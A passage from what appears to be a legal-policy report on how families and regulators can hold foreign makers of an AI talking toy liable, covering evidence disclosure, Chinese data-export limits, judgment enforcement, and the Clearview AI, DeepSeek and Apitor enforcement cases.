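| Standing instruction and filter settings | Hardware maker; the developer receives the instruction with each request | Whether the bear's design allowed the answer |
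| Exact version of the model | Developer; the hardware maker may have recorded the model's name | Whether an update changed the bear's answers |
| Safety tests | Each company, for its own tests | What the companies knew about the risk |

The family has the bear, the app and the child's own account. They should film the bear answering the same question as soon as possible, because the model behind it may change.

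The developer may not keep its copy for long either. OpenAI's documentation in 2025 gave 30 days as the normal limit for keeping API text to check for abuse, so that copy could be deleted months before the hardware maker receives the claim. The parents should immediately ask both companies in writing to preserve everything, and should include the time of the conversation. The developer sees only the hardware maker's account, so without the time it would have to search a huge number of requests.

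The parents can also ask the hardware maker for a copy of their child's data under the General Data Protection Regulation without suing first. The maker generally has to answer within a month, though it may ignore this request too.

### The duty to disclose

German courts have traditionally been reluctant to make a party hand over evidence that helps its opponent. Article 9 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive changes this for product claims. The defendant has to disclose relevant evidence it has once the family has presented enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, and the film of the bear might well be enough.

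The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the hardware maker sent thousands of pages of server logs. The parents have the same duty to disclose, so the hardware maker could ask for the conversation history on their phone.

*Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the response to the draft law from DIHK, Germany's national chamber of commerce, argued that the new right to disclosure contradicts fundamental principles of German civil procedure and that companies would need elaborate records to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. The government's bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), estimated that disclosure would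 cost all companies together only about €26,000 a year, which looks very low if claimants use the right often.

A defendant that refuses faces the presumption of a defect. To rebut it, the defendant would need evidence, probably the same evidence it withheld.

The presumption has an important limit, because the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's own disposal. In variant A, the German retailer never had the transcripts, so it does not fail to disclose anything by not producing them. If the hardware maker refused, the presumption would probably apply only to the hardware maker. It therefore helps most against the company that is hardest to collect from. (A retailer with a contractual right to see transcripts might have to use it, but no court has decided this.)

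### Chinese limits on sending evidence abroad

The hardware maker may reply that Chinese law forbids it to disclose anything. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law prohibits giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. Global Law Office (2021) pointed out that this covers even data a company volunteers, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the article as a blocking statute. China's Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule.

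In practice, the rule is looser than it sounds. In CTILS's *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (2025), lawyers at the Chinese firm Jingtian & Gongcheng report that before 2023, the justice ministry reviewed each company's application together with the Supreme People's Court and the internet regulator. More recently, the ministry's centre for judicial assistance told the firm that it no longer handles such applications for civil cases. Unless the evidence contains state secrets, the company follows the ordinary rules on sending data abroad, which may require no approval for small amounts.

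Those ordinary rules waive the usual formalities for a company that collects personal information abroad, processes it in China and sends it out again, provided it adds no personal information or "important data" from China. A German child's conversation with the bear should qualify, so a hardware maker could probably send the transcript to Germany to use in its own defence. However, the lawyers are reporting what officials told them, and they warn that the practice could change again.

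Decree 835, China's blocking rule, adds little here. Its Article 19 leaves data security and judicial assistance to the laws on those subjects, according to Zheng, Ying and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun.

The directive contains no exception for foreign secrecy laws. A German court could take Chinese law into account when deciding whether disclosure is proportionate, but the presumption would probably apply to a company that never sought permission.

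The Leipzig court can also request the evidence officially from the Chinese justice ministry under the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention. A Chinese court then obtains the evidence from the company. The HCCH's *China* page on evidence gives a waiting time of 6 to 12 months. The request should name specific documents, because China restricts broad searches before trial. The German judge also may not question a witness in China, even by video, so if the hardware maker's engineer won't travel, a Chinese judge has to ask the questions.

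In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that litigants do not have to use the Hague Evidence Convention, so an American judge can directly order a Chinese defendant to produce documents. One American court decided that a company's duties under US disclosure rules count as legal duties under China's privacy law, so the company does not need individual consent. Chinese lawyers have criticised that reading.

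### American help for a German case

Section 1782 of Title 28 of the United States Code lets federal courts help gather evidence for foreign litigation. The family can ask the federal court for the developer's district to order the developer to produce documents or answer questions for use in Leipzig. It can do this even before it sues, provided the German case is within reasonable contemplation.

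The court has discretion, and in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider, including whether the foreign court could get the evidence itself, whether it would welcome the help, and whether the request is too burdensome. The first factor weighs against a family that has already sued the developer in Germany, since the Leipzig court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It favors a family that has sued only a German retailer and needs to know which model was inside the bear.

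The procedure needs American lawyers, whose fees could easily exceed €15,000, so it makes much more sense for a claim as large as the €2 million one.

### Getting the judgment recognised

If the family wins in Germany, the judgment has no automatic force in California or China, where a local court has to recognise it before anyone can seize property.

| Where the company's assets are | Basis for enforcing a German judgment | Main difficulty |
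|---|---|---|
| Another EU country | Brussels I Recast; no separate recognition procedure | Few, apart from finding the assets |
| United Kingdom | 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, for cases begun since 1 July 2025; otherwise national law | The convention may not cover the burn claim |
| United States | State law | Whether the German court had jurisdiction by American standards |
| China | Reciprocity | Little evidence that Chinese courts enforce German money judgments |

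The 2019 convention is the main attempt to make judgments easier to recognise and enforce abroad. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, shows that it binds the UK, Ukraine, Uruguay and the EU (except Denmark), and since 2026 also Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed it.

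The 2019 Hague judgments convention covers consumer contracts, according to HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 judgments convention comes into force in UK* (2025), so it could help a parent collect a refund awarded by a court. Stephens Scown says the convention excludes privacy claims, so it probably couldn't be used to enforce a judgment over leaked recordings of the child's voice.

Even if China and the United States joined the convention, the family's judgment might not qualify. For physical injuries, the convention protects a judgment if the act or omission that directly caused the harm took place in the country where the court sits. An injury there is not enough. The family would argue that the bear spoke in Leipzig, but the hardware maker would say that its own acts took place in Shenzhen. The judgment could also qualify on other grounds, for example if the company defended the case without disputing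 jurisdiction.

In the United States, each state has its own law on foreign judgments. California's law favours the family because the developer must show why the court should refuse, and enforcement does not depend on whether Germany would enforce a Californian judgment. The developer can still object that it never received proper notice, or that the Leipzig court had no jurisdiction over it because it dealt only with a customer in China.

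The hardware maker is therefore easier for the family to hold liable than the developer, but harder to collect from.

### China's reciprocity practice

China and Germany have no treaty on judgments. Without one, a Chinese court recognises a foreign judgment only on the basis of reciprocity, which broadly means that the other country would do the same for a Chinese judgment. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court in 2022 made this test easier to meet. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) explains that it can now be enough for the foreign country's law to permit recognition of a Chinese judgment, even if no court there has yet recognised one.

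Chinese courts recognised and enforced 972 foreign judgments in 2025, twice as many as the year before. That total probably includes many divorces, which are of no use to the family. China Justice Observer's *December 2025 Update* (2025) leaves out divorces and lists only 120 cases over the years, six of which involve Germany. The 120 include foreign decisions on Chinese judgments.

Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments and refused to enforce others. ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025) reports a successful application on a large commercial claim. In *Sunvalley Solar v. Baoding Tianwei*, a Chinese court refused to enforce an American default judgment because the parties had agreed to arbitrate, and the Chinese company had not waived that agreement by failing to appear in the American court.

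There is little precedent for recognising German judgments in China. Advant Beiten's *Arbitration Awards vs. Court Judgments* (2026) says that Chinese courts have recognised only German divorce judgments. This is slightly too narrow, since a Beijing court in 2023 recognised an order from Aachen appointing an insolvency administrator. Neither kind of case shows that the family could collect €15,000.

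China Justice Observer reports that in April 2021 the regional court in Saarbrücken, Germany, refused to recognise a Shanghai judgment, partly because it found no guarantee that Chinese courts would recognise German judgments in return. Advant Beiten calls this a chicken-and-egg question, because each country's refusals give the other a reason to refuse.

China Justice Observer (2022) is more optimistic and argues that few German money judgments are enforced in China mainly because creditors don't apply. This could be right, since few applications would lead to few successes. But the site's editors also offer to handle such applications, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. A family with a small claim probably won't want to be the test case.

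The parents could instead sue the hardware maker in China from the start. A Chinese judgment needs no recognition there, and Chinese law generally lets the law of the injured person's home govern a product claim. But they would have to run a case in Chinese, several thousand miles away.

### Assets within reach

None of these problems arises with the retailer in variants A and B. If the retailer does not pay, the family can have its German bank account or stock seized.

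A foreign company may also have assets in the EU. A marketplace may owe the Chinese seller money from recent sales, or the seller may keep stock in a Polish warehouse. The family can ask a German court to freeze assets in Germany before judgment. Under German law, it is a sufficient reason that the family would otherwise have to enforce the judgment in a country where reciprocity is not guaranteed. The family has to act quickly, because a seller can withdraw its marketplace balance in a day. If the order was unjustified, the family may have to compensate the seller.

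### Why arbitration helps the retailer but not the child

Companies that trade with China often agree to arbitrate instead of going to court. The New York Convention of 1958 requires its 173 member states, including Germany, China and the United States, to enforce foreign arbitral awards, with narrow exceptions. A court cannot refuse merely because the arbitrators got the law wrong. Chinese courts approved 108 foreign awards in 2025, far fewer than the 972 judgments, but enforcing an award does not depend on reciprocity between China and Germany.

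So a German retailer that has compensated the child would often do better with an arbitration clause in its supply contract than with a clause choosing the courts in Hamburg. But arbitrators are not ordinarily bound by the German court's decision in the child's case. If the court found the bear defective and the arbitrators disagreed, the retailer would be left with the loss. The supply contract should specify whether the arbitrators must accept the court's findings.

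The child cannot use that clause because she is not a party to the contract. She and the hardware maker could agree to arbitrate after the accident, but a company that is safe from a German judgment has little reason to agree to arbitration when a Chinese court would enforce the award. An arbitration clause in the bear's app would not help her either, because German law generally requires a consumer to sign an arbitration agreement in a separate document. Tapping "accept" is not enough, and the hardware maker could itself raise this objection to avoid paying.

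## Regulators against companies with no local presence

If the Leipzig family wins €15,000 from the Californian model developer, a California court may help to collect it, but the court will almost certainly refuse to enforce a German regulator's €15 million fine against the same company. Courts have long declined to carry out another state's punishments, and the regulator's larger staff and wider powers don't change that.

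### Why courts do not collect foreign fines

US Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825, in a case about a captured slave ship: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." One reason is that a fine serves the policy of the government that imposes it, so a foreign court that collected it would be working for that government. Another is diplomatic, since a judge who collected some countries' fines and refused others would have to decide which foreign policies deserved help.

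It can be hard to tell a penalty from compensation. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a creditor had a New York judgment against a company director who had signed a false statement about the company's capital. New York law made such directors liable for the company's debts. Maryland's courts called this liability a penalty and refused to enforce the judgment. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because the law gave creditors a private remedy and did not punish an offence against the public.

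Foreign courts generally won't enforce a regulator's fine, because it is a penalty paid to the state. California and New York exclude fines from their statutes on recognising foreign money judgments, and the 2019 Hague convention on judgments excludes administrative matters. EU countries collect some of each other's penalties under separate rules, but they have no general arrangement for this with the United States or China.

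Regulators do better in foreign courts when they seek money for victims. In 2009 the English Court of Appeal upheld a freeze on assets in England that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had requested so that it could return the proceeds of an alleged fraud to investors.

Otherwise the regulator has to find property in its own country that belongs to the company. In variants A and B, a German authority that had fined the hardware maker could try to seize any money the retailer still owed the maker for the last shipment of bears. If a company has no European customers, there are no such debts to seize.

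### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from websites and social media and turns each face into a numerical code. It sells searches of the resulting database, mainly to police forces and security agencies. A customer uploads a photo and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, Clearview claims to have more than 60 billion photos.

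Regulators in five European countries have fined the company under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or its British version:

| Country | Date of decision | Amount | Appeal | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | None | None reported |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in the courts | None reported |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | None | Unpaid in September 2024 |
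| France | October 2022 | €20 million | None | Unpaid in September 2024 |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million, for not complying with the first decision | None | None reported |
| Netherlands | May 2024, announced that September | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the violations continued | None | Regulator did not expect any |

The EU fines come to €95.7 million, and noyb says Clearview challenged none of those decisions. In 2024, the Dutch technology site Computable reported that the French and Greek fines were unpaid (*AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning*). The British charity Privacy International concluded in *Clearview and the long arm of the law* that Clearview had "rejected, ignored or evaded" its fines.

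The second French penalty against Clearview shows how little a regulator gains by penalizing a company that ignores it. France had given Clearview two months to prove that it had stopped collecting data on people in France without a legal basis, and Clearview sent nothing, according to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators (EDPB's *Facial recognition*). Clearview had already ignored a €20 million fine, so it had no obvious reason to pay the second penalty of €5.2 million.

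In the Netherlands, Clearview never lodged an objection to its fine, so it lost its right to appeal and the fine is final. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) quotes the company's chief legal officer calling the fine "unenforceable". The regulator told Dutch broadcaster NOS that it didn't expect payment, though it called that outcome unacceptable, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) notes that the regulator could not simply send a bailiff to America.

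### The GDPR's territorial test

Article 3 of the GDPR covers a company's use of personal data in three main situations:

- The company uses the data in the context of an establishment in the EU, such as a branch office.
- It has no EU establishment, but its use of the data relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, even free ones.
- It has no EU establishment, but its use of the data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU, as far as that behaviour takes place there.

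The UK kept essentially the same test after Brexit, with the UK in place of the EU.

The GDPR clearly covers the Shenzhen hardware maker if it sells a talking service to German families. The Californian model developer handles the child's words on the hardware maker's behalf. The test in the European Data Protection Board's guidance is whether that work relates to the hardware maker's offer in Europe, and for the bear it plainly does. So the GDPR probably covers the developer's part too, even if the developer has no office in the EU.

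Clearview is harder because it denies doing business in Europe. When France fined the company, its then chief executive argued that EU privacy law did not reach a company without French customers or offices (Fortune, 2024). But a company can monitor people in France without either, so the dispute is about monitoring. Clearview answers that it only gathers pictures automatically, without anyone watching the people in them. It adds that its customers are foreign police and security agencies, and that one country should not regulate how another carries out such work. Lawyers call this respect between states comity.

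The UK's Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from lower tribunals, rejected these arguments on 6 October 2025. It interpreted "behavioural monitoring" broadly, according to its summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The term can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone can later use it to profile a person, even if no human is watching. The law also applies to a company whose work relates to monitoring by others, such as its customers.

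On comity, the tribunal held that the GDPR's exemption for activities outside EU law covers matters that member states have kept for themselves, and that a private company does not qualify just because its customers are states. Privacy International, which intervened in the case, quotes the tribunal's view that Clearview and its clients were no more "merged" than the parties to any transaction that transfers electronic data.

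Clearview is right that a British order to delete every British face would change what American police can do, since a detective could no longer use it to identify a British suspect. But nearly any rule for an international supplier affects its customers. If that were enough for an exemption, a company could escape privacy law by selling only to governments.

The tribunal's reading of "relates to" would also help a regulator in the bear's case. If the hardware maker built a profile of the child from her conversations and another company stored the recordings, the storage company could come under the UK's rules even though it did no profiling itself.

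### The British appeal

The UK is the only country in Europe where Clearview has contested its fine. In October 2023, the First-tier Tribunal held that the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, had no power to issue the fine. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. In December 2025, it gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the Commissioner's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

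The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and appears not to have ruled by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the issues from Privacy International's written argument, which is an opponent's account. Privacy International says the appeal fails if Clearview itself monitors people in the UK. If only its customers do, the Commissioner can still win, but the court has to decide whether Clearview's work relates to their monitoring, and then whether it is exempt because those customers are foreign states.

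Even if the Commissioner won completely, the case would go back to the First-tier Tribunal. Four and a half years after the fine, the tribunal has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law, because the parties have so far argued only about jurisdiction. If the fine survives, the Commissioner will still face the American rule against collecting foreign penalties.

Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). Deleting only UK residents' data would presumably be difficult, because a face does not show where its owner lives. The fear is still odd, since the company has kept operating despite similar orders from EU regulators. Perhaps it worries more about investors, or about police forces that would hesitate to buy from a supplier with a final judgment against it.

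### When a regulator has something to hold

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the service unlawfully. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations that they may not use it either. These measures can stop a country's police from using Clearview, but they do not remove anyone's face from its database.

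American claimants got further because Clearview is based in their country. The American Civil Liberties Union led a lawsuit against it under Illinois's biometric data law. Clearview settled in 2022, agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the US and not to supply Illinois police for five years. In a separate class action, a federal judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave the claimants a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million, because the company couldn't afford a large cash payment. Both were private cases, so the rule about penalties did not arise.

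A local office does not guarantee quick payment. Ireland's privacy regulator supervises many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent. The main reason is that a court has to confirm an Irish fine before it becomes payable, and companies can appeal for years. If the fine stands, though, the regulator can find the company's offices and bank accounts. The Dutch regulator, by contrast, already has a final decision against Clearview but nowhere to enforce it.

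A regulator can also use access to customers as leverage. OpenAI had no office in the EU when Italy's privacy authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data in March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about a month later after adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of data for training. The authority had leverage because OpenAI wanted Italian users, but this didn't apply to Clearview, which needed only images of Italians' faces and could collect them from websites without the authority's permission.

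### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

In January 2025, a chatbot app from the Chinese company DeepSeek reached the top of many download charts. The company had no European office and stored users' data in China. Several regulators confronted it within weeks, and it responded very differently to each.

Italy's privacy authority asked what data DeepSeek collected and where that data went. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day, and the companies behind it told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The order was directed at DeepSeek, not at internet providers, so it did not by itself make the website unreachable, although newspapers called it a block.

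South Korea's privacy commission had more success. DeepSeek appointed a local agent, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, without proper consent. DeepSeek stopped those transfers on 10 April. It also revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

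Berlin's privacy commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to stop unlawful data transfers to China or withdraw its apps. DeepSeek did neither. In June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. A store that receives such a notice must examine it promptly, and risks liability if it leaves clearly illegal content in place. But a notice, unlike an order, leaves the decision to the store, and Apple and Google did not immediately remove the apps.

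Italy eventually obtained concessions from DeepSeek too, although the company had denied doing business there. They came through a different regulator, the competition authority, which also enforces consumer law and had objected that DeepSeek gave users too little warning about false answers. The authority closed its investigation in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to provide clearer warnings, including in Italian.

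One explanation is that the consumer authority asked for better warnings, which DeepSeek could provide easily, whereas moving European data out of China would have meant rebuilding part of its service. The South Korean changes were more demanding, but they did not involve moving DeepSeek's main servers.

### Apitor's suspended penalty

The closest real case to the bear's hardware maker is Apitor, a Shenzhen robot toy company that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued over children's privacy in September 2025. Children aged 6 to 14 build and program the robots with an app. The app required Android users to turn on location sharing, and notification software in the app, made by another Chinese company, then collected the children's precise locations without parental consent.

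The settlement suspended the whole $500,000 penalty, which becomes due only if Apitor misrepresented its finances. The company had to delete the data it collected unlawfully, get parents' consent in future, and make sure third-party software in its app followed the same rules.

This is a weak punishment. A larger competitor might conclude that it can break the rule without paying if its accounts look bad enough. But the FTC got Apitor, a Shenzhen company, to accept a US court order on how it treats children's data, while European regulators never got Clearview to accept a comparable order. Apitor sold its toys to American families, so it had a market to protect. Whether it has kept its promises is unclear, because an outsider can't easily check what a toy's app sends to China.

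### What each tool needs

| Tool | What the regulator needs | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Local representative | A company willing to appoint one | A channel to DeepSeek in South Korea; none to Clearview in the EU |
| App stores | A product that depends on an app | Pressure on DeepSeek in South Korea; no immediate removal in Germany |
| Marketplaces | An identifiable listing | The Luocute bunny went off sale, then returned under another seller |
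| Customs seizure | Goods that officers can find at the border | Stops individual shipments |
| Network blocking | A known server address and cooperative internet providers | No use against Clearview, whose customers were elsewhere |
| Directors' personal liability | Proof against a director who can be reached | No reported conviction or payment in the Clearview case |
| Cooperation between agencies | A willing agency in the other country | Shared evidence on Clearview, but no collected fine |

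A local representative is most useful with a company that already wants to cooperate. The Dutch regulator found that Clearview had broken the GDPR by not appointing one (EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*), and Austria's regulator had ordered it to appoint one a year earlier. Neither regulator could make Clearview comply. Even when a company appoints a representative, the regulator may gain only a postal address, because an English court held in 2021 that a GDPR representative was not liable for the foreign company's own breaches. Under the EU's new product liability rules, however, a manufacturer's representative is liable to injured people.

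Regulators have more leverage through app stores because two companies, both with large European operations, control most of the market. In 2021, France made app stores and search engines drop Wish, an American marketplace, after inspectors found that 95% of the toys they tested from it broke the rules. France allowed Wish back in 2023, after the company had tightened its checks. The European Commission is now looking at the same approach for AI. It is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how apps that make fake nude images reach users, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the day the ban began. Removing the bear's setup app would stop most new buyers from connecting the toy to their wifi, unless the hardware maker let them do it through a web page.

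Marketplaces and customs officers deal with the object itself, so they don't need the hardware maker's cooperation, but they have to be able to recognise the bear. This is difficult because a seller can rename a listing in minutes, and a parcel labelled "plush toy" looks like millions of others.

Network blocking could work better against a toy than against a website. Determined adults can get round a website block with software that disguises their location, but few parents will do that to keep a toy bear working. EU product law lets authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website as a last resort against a serious risk. It is less clear that this power covers the server that supplies the bear's answers. The hardware maker might also get round a block by moving the service to another address with an update.

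European campaigners now favour personal liability as a tool against Clearview. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M* reports that Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the Dutch authority, argues that directors are already liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. Computable reported that the authority was also examining whether an arrest warrant for the directors would be possible if they entered the EU. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers.

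The Austrian offence carries up to a year in prison. That is probably just enough for a European arrest warrant, but extradition from the United States generally requires an offence with a maximum sentence of more than a year. A convicted manager could therefore live in the United States without being extradited, but might be arrested on a trip to the EU. That risk might worry an executive who travels to Europe for work, but it would matter much less to the owner of a small factory in Shenzhen, whom a prosecutor would first have to identify.

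Agencies cooperate fairly well on evidence. The British and Australian privacy regulators investigated Clearview together, and a 2006 US law allows the FTC to gather evidence for a foreign agency if the conduct resembles conduct that American law forbids. The European Commission passes details of dangerous Chinese products to the authorities in China, who can visit the factory. None of these arrangements lets one agency collect another's fine. The Australian regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces in 2021 and announced in 2024 that it would take no further action, although it had no confirmation that the company had complied.

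### Changed conduct, lost access and existing owners

| Case | Did the company change its conduct? | What happened to existing users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Yes | Lost access for about a month |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Yes, including its data transfers | Kept access |
| DeepSeek, Italian consumer case | Yes, through clearer warnings | Kept access |
| Apitor, US | Promised to, under a court order | Kept their toys |
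| DeepSeek, Italian privacy case | No known change to its data storage | Could keep copies of the app already on their phones |
| My Friend Cayla, Germany | No known redesign; the doll was banned | The regulator told parents to disable their dolls |
| Clearview, EU | No | Not applicable; the people affected were never its users |

The companies that changed all wanted customers in the regulator's country, and the changes cost less than losing them. The regulators' influence is hard to measure. DeepSeek was also under pressure from bad publicity and from government departments that had banned its app on their devices, and it might have fixed some of these problems anyway.

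Cutting access is sometimes all that a regulator can do, and for a bear that directs children to matches, it may be enough. But how the regulator cuts access matters a great deal to families who already own the bear. If Amazon removes the listing, nobody can buy the bear there, but those already sold keep talking. If Apple and Google remove the app, existing copies generally keep working, but a parent who buys a new phone may be unable to reinstall it. The app may also stop receiving updates, including any that would make the bear safer.

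Blocking the server protects every child at once, but it also stops the bear from talking. The same happens when a model developer closes the toymaker's account, as OpenAI did with FoloToy's, unless the toymaker finds another model. A German retailer would probably owe a refund, but a parent who bought directly from China may never get one.

A block also does nothing about recordings already in Shenzhen. It may stop parents from deleting them through the app, or from saving the conversation history they would need to claim compensation for a burn. A regulator that plans to block a bear should therefore tell owners first and, if the danger allows, give them a few days to download what they need.

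## Proposals to make sure someone within reach can pay

Blocking the bear's server may protect other children, but it does not compensate a child who is already hurt. In variant C, if the bear was shipped by air directly from Shenzhen and the Californian model was not defective, every company liable to the child may be in China.

Lawmakers and academics have suggested several ways to close this gap:

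| Proposal | Who would pay the child in variant C | Who would bear the cost | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent for court papers | Still the foreign company | Foreign companies, a little | The agent owes the family nothing |
| Marketplace as importer | The marketplace | Sellers and buyers, through fees and prices | Sales through the seller's own website |
| Compulsory insurance or a deposit | The insurer, or whoever holds the deposit | Sellers, then buyers | Exclusions, low limits and uninsured parcels |
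| All claims directed to one company | That company | Its customers | A company that is itself out of reach |
| Liability split by contribution | Each company, for its own share | The companies at fault, and the child for any share she can't collect | A large share for an unreachable company |
| Compensation fund | The fund | Whoever pays the levy | Too little money, or too strict a test of proof |

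### A local agent for foreign developers

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would make developers strictly liable for defective AI systems. Before offering a system in the United States, a foreign developer would have to name an agent there to receive court papers. The Attorney General would publish a register of agents and could ask a court to stop a foreign developer without one from offering its system in the country.

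Suppose the Chinese seller posts the bear to a family in Ohio. The bill defines a developer broadly enough to include the hardware maker, which designed the bear's AI system. The family could serve its claim on the agent in days instead of waiting months for China's justice ministry to deliver it. But the bill doesn't require the hardware maker or its agent to have money or insurance in the United States. Nor does it say that naming an agent means accepting the jurisdiction of American courts. An older bill, the Foreign Manufacturers Legal Accountability Act, did say so, but Congress never passed it.

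A more useful provision lets the victim recover the same compensation from the "deployer", meaning anyone who uses or operates the system, if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. That would work well for a Chinese hiring tool run by an American employer. It would help little in the bear's case, because the hardware maker operates the system and a marketplace that only sells the toy arguably does not. Read literally, the definition also covers the parent, who uses the bear for personal purposes, though the sponsors almost certainly did not intend that.

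Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025. Hawley argued in a press release, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and should be able to sue AI companies too. Parents who ordered the toy car from Shenzhen would have much the same trouble collecting as they would from a foreign AI company. The tracking site BillTrack50 lists five sponsors and no action since the bill went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, and Durbin is retiring.

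The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which could raise due process concerns, according to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. Two newer proposals focus on widening liability, which does not by itself ensure that a claimant can collect from a foreign company. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes one that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The other would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

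The EU's new product liability rules already go further than the AI LEAD Act by making a manufacturer's authorised representative liable. But the representative may have no assets. A German limited company needs only €25,000 in share capital, and it could represent 200 toymakers. EU rules on medical devices partly address this by requiring manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability. A similar rule for toys would have to apply to representatives too, which would raise their fees.

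### Marketplaces as importers

The EU has already taken a large step in this direction with a new customs code, *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026), published in September. Platforms and sellers that send goods directly to EU buyers will count as importers, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight* (2026). They will have to ensure that the goods comply with EU law, and they will need either a base in the EU or a representative there that customs authorities have certified as reliable.

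Part of the change took effect on 1 July 2026. The platform or its representative must now pay a new €3 duty on small packages, and the buyer no longer counts as the importer, according to *Who pays for the parcel* (2026), a factsheet from the European consumer organisation BEUC. Fines for the most serious breaches of the new code can reach 6% of the value of the company's imports in the previous year (The Brussels Times' *EU targets non-EU platforms with strict customs reforms and penalties overhaul* (2026)).

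It is much less clear that the marketplace would have to compensate the child. The customs code determines who answers to customs officers. The Product Liability Directive has its own definition of an importer, and the family would have to argue that a company with a duty to make sure the bear complies has also placed it on the EU market. Dirk Gotink, who steered the reform through the European Parliament, said its essential part was to "transfer liability for the product from the consumer to the importer" (Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council decide to reform European Customs Code*). He was presumably talking about customs duties and compliance, since consumers were never liable for compensating themselves for their own injuries.

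The marketplace also has a strong argument that it is not an importer. The directive makes marketplaces liable only under special conditions, which would have little purpose if every marketplace were an importer. The EU could settle the question by adding a sentence to the directive that makes such marketplaces liable, and this one would then owe the child the full €15,000.

Prices would rise, and some small sellers would disappear. A marketplace that is liable for every toy will demand indemnities and insurance, and it may drop sellers who can't provide them, including careful ones. A large marketplace could absorb the risk more easily than a new competitor. But a German retailer that imports the same bear already carries this liability and has to cover it in its prices. Direct sellers can charge less partly because they don't cover it, which leaves the child to bear the risk.

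American experience suggests that marketplaces can adapt. In 2021, a year after the California ruling on the exploding laptop battery, Amazon began paying injury and damage claims of up to $1,000 itself. It also requires sellers with more than $10,000 of monthly sales on its US site to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance. Many small sellers remain on the site. How much the ruling influenced Amazon's changes is unclear.

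A rule for marketplaces doesn't help if the hardware maker sells from its own website, as FoloToy did with Kumma. Under the customs code, the hardware maker would be the importer and would need a certified customs representative in the EU. That representative is not automatically an authorised representative under the liability directive, so the EU would also have to make the customs representative liable.

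### Compulsory insurance and deposits

Compulsory insurance works well for cars. EU law lets an injured person claim directly from the driver's insurer, and each member state has a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. With similar rules for talking toys, the Leipzig family could claim from an insurer in the EU even if the hardware maker never responded.

But insurance is harder to check on a toy than on a car, which has a number plate. A customs officer can't tell from a parcel whether the bear inside is insured. The digital product passport that toys will need from August 2030 could include proof of insurance. Until then, the marketplace is probably best placed to check.

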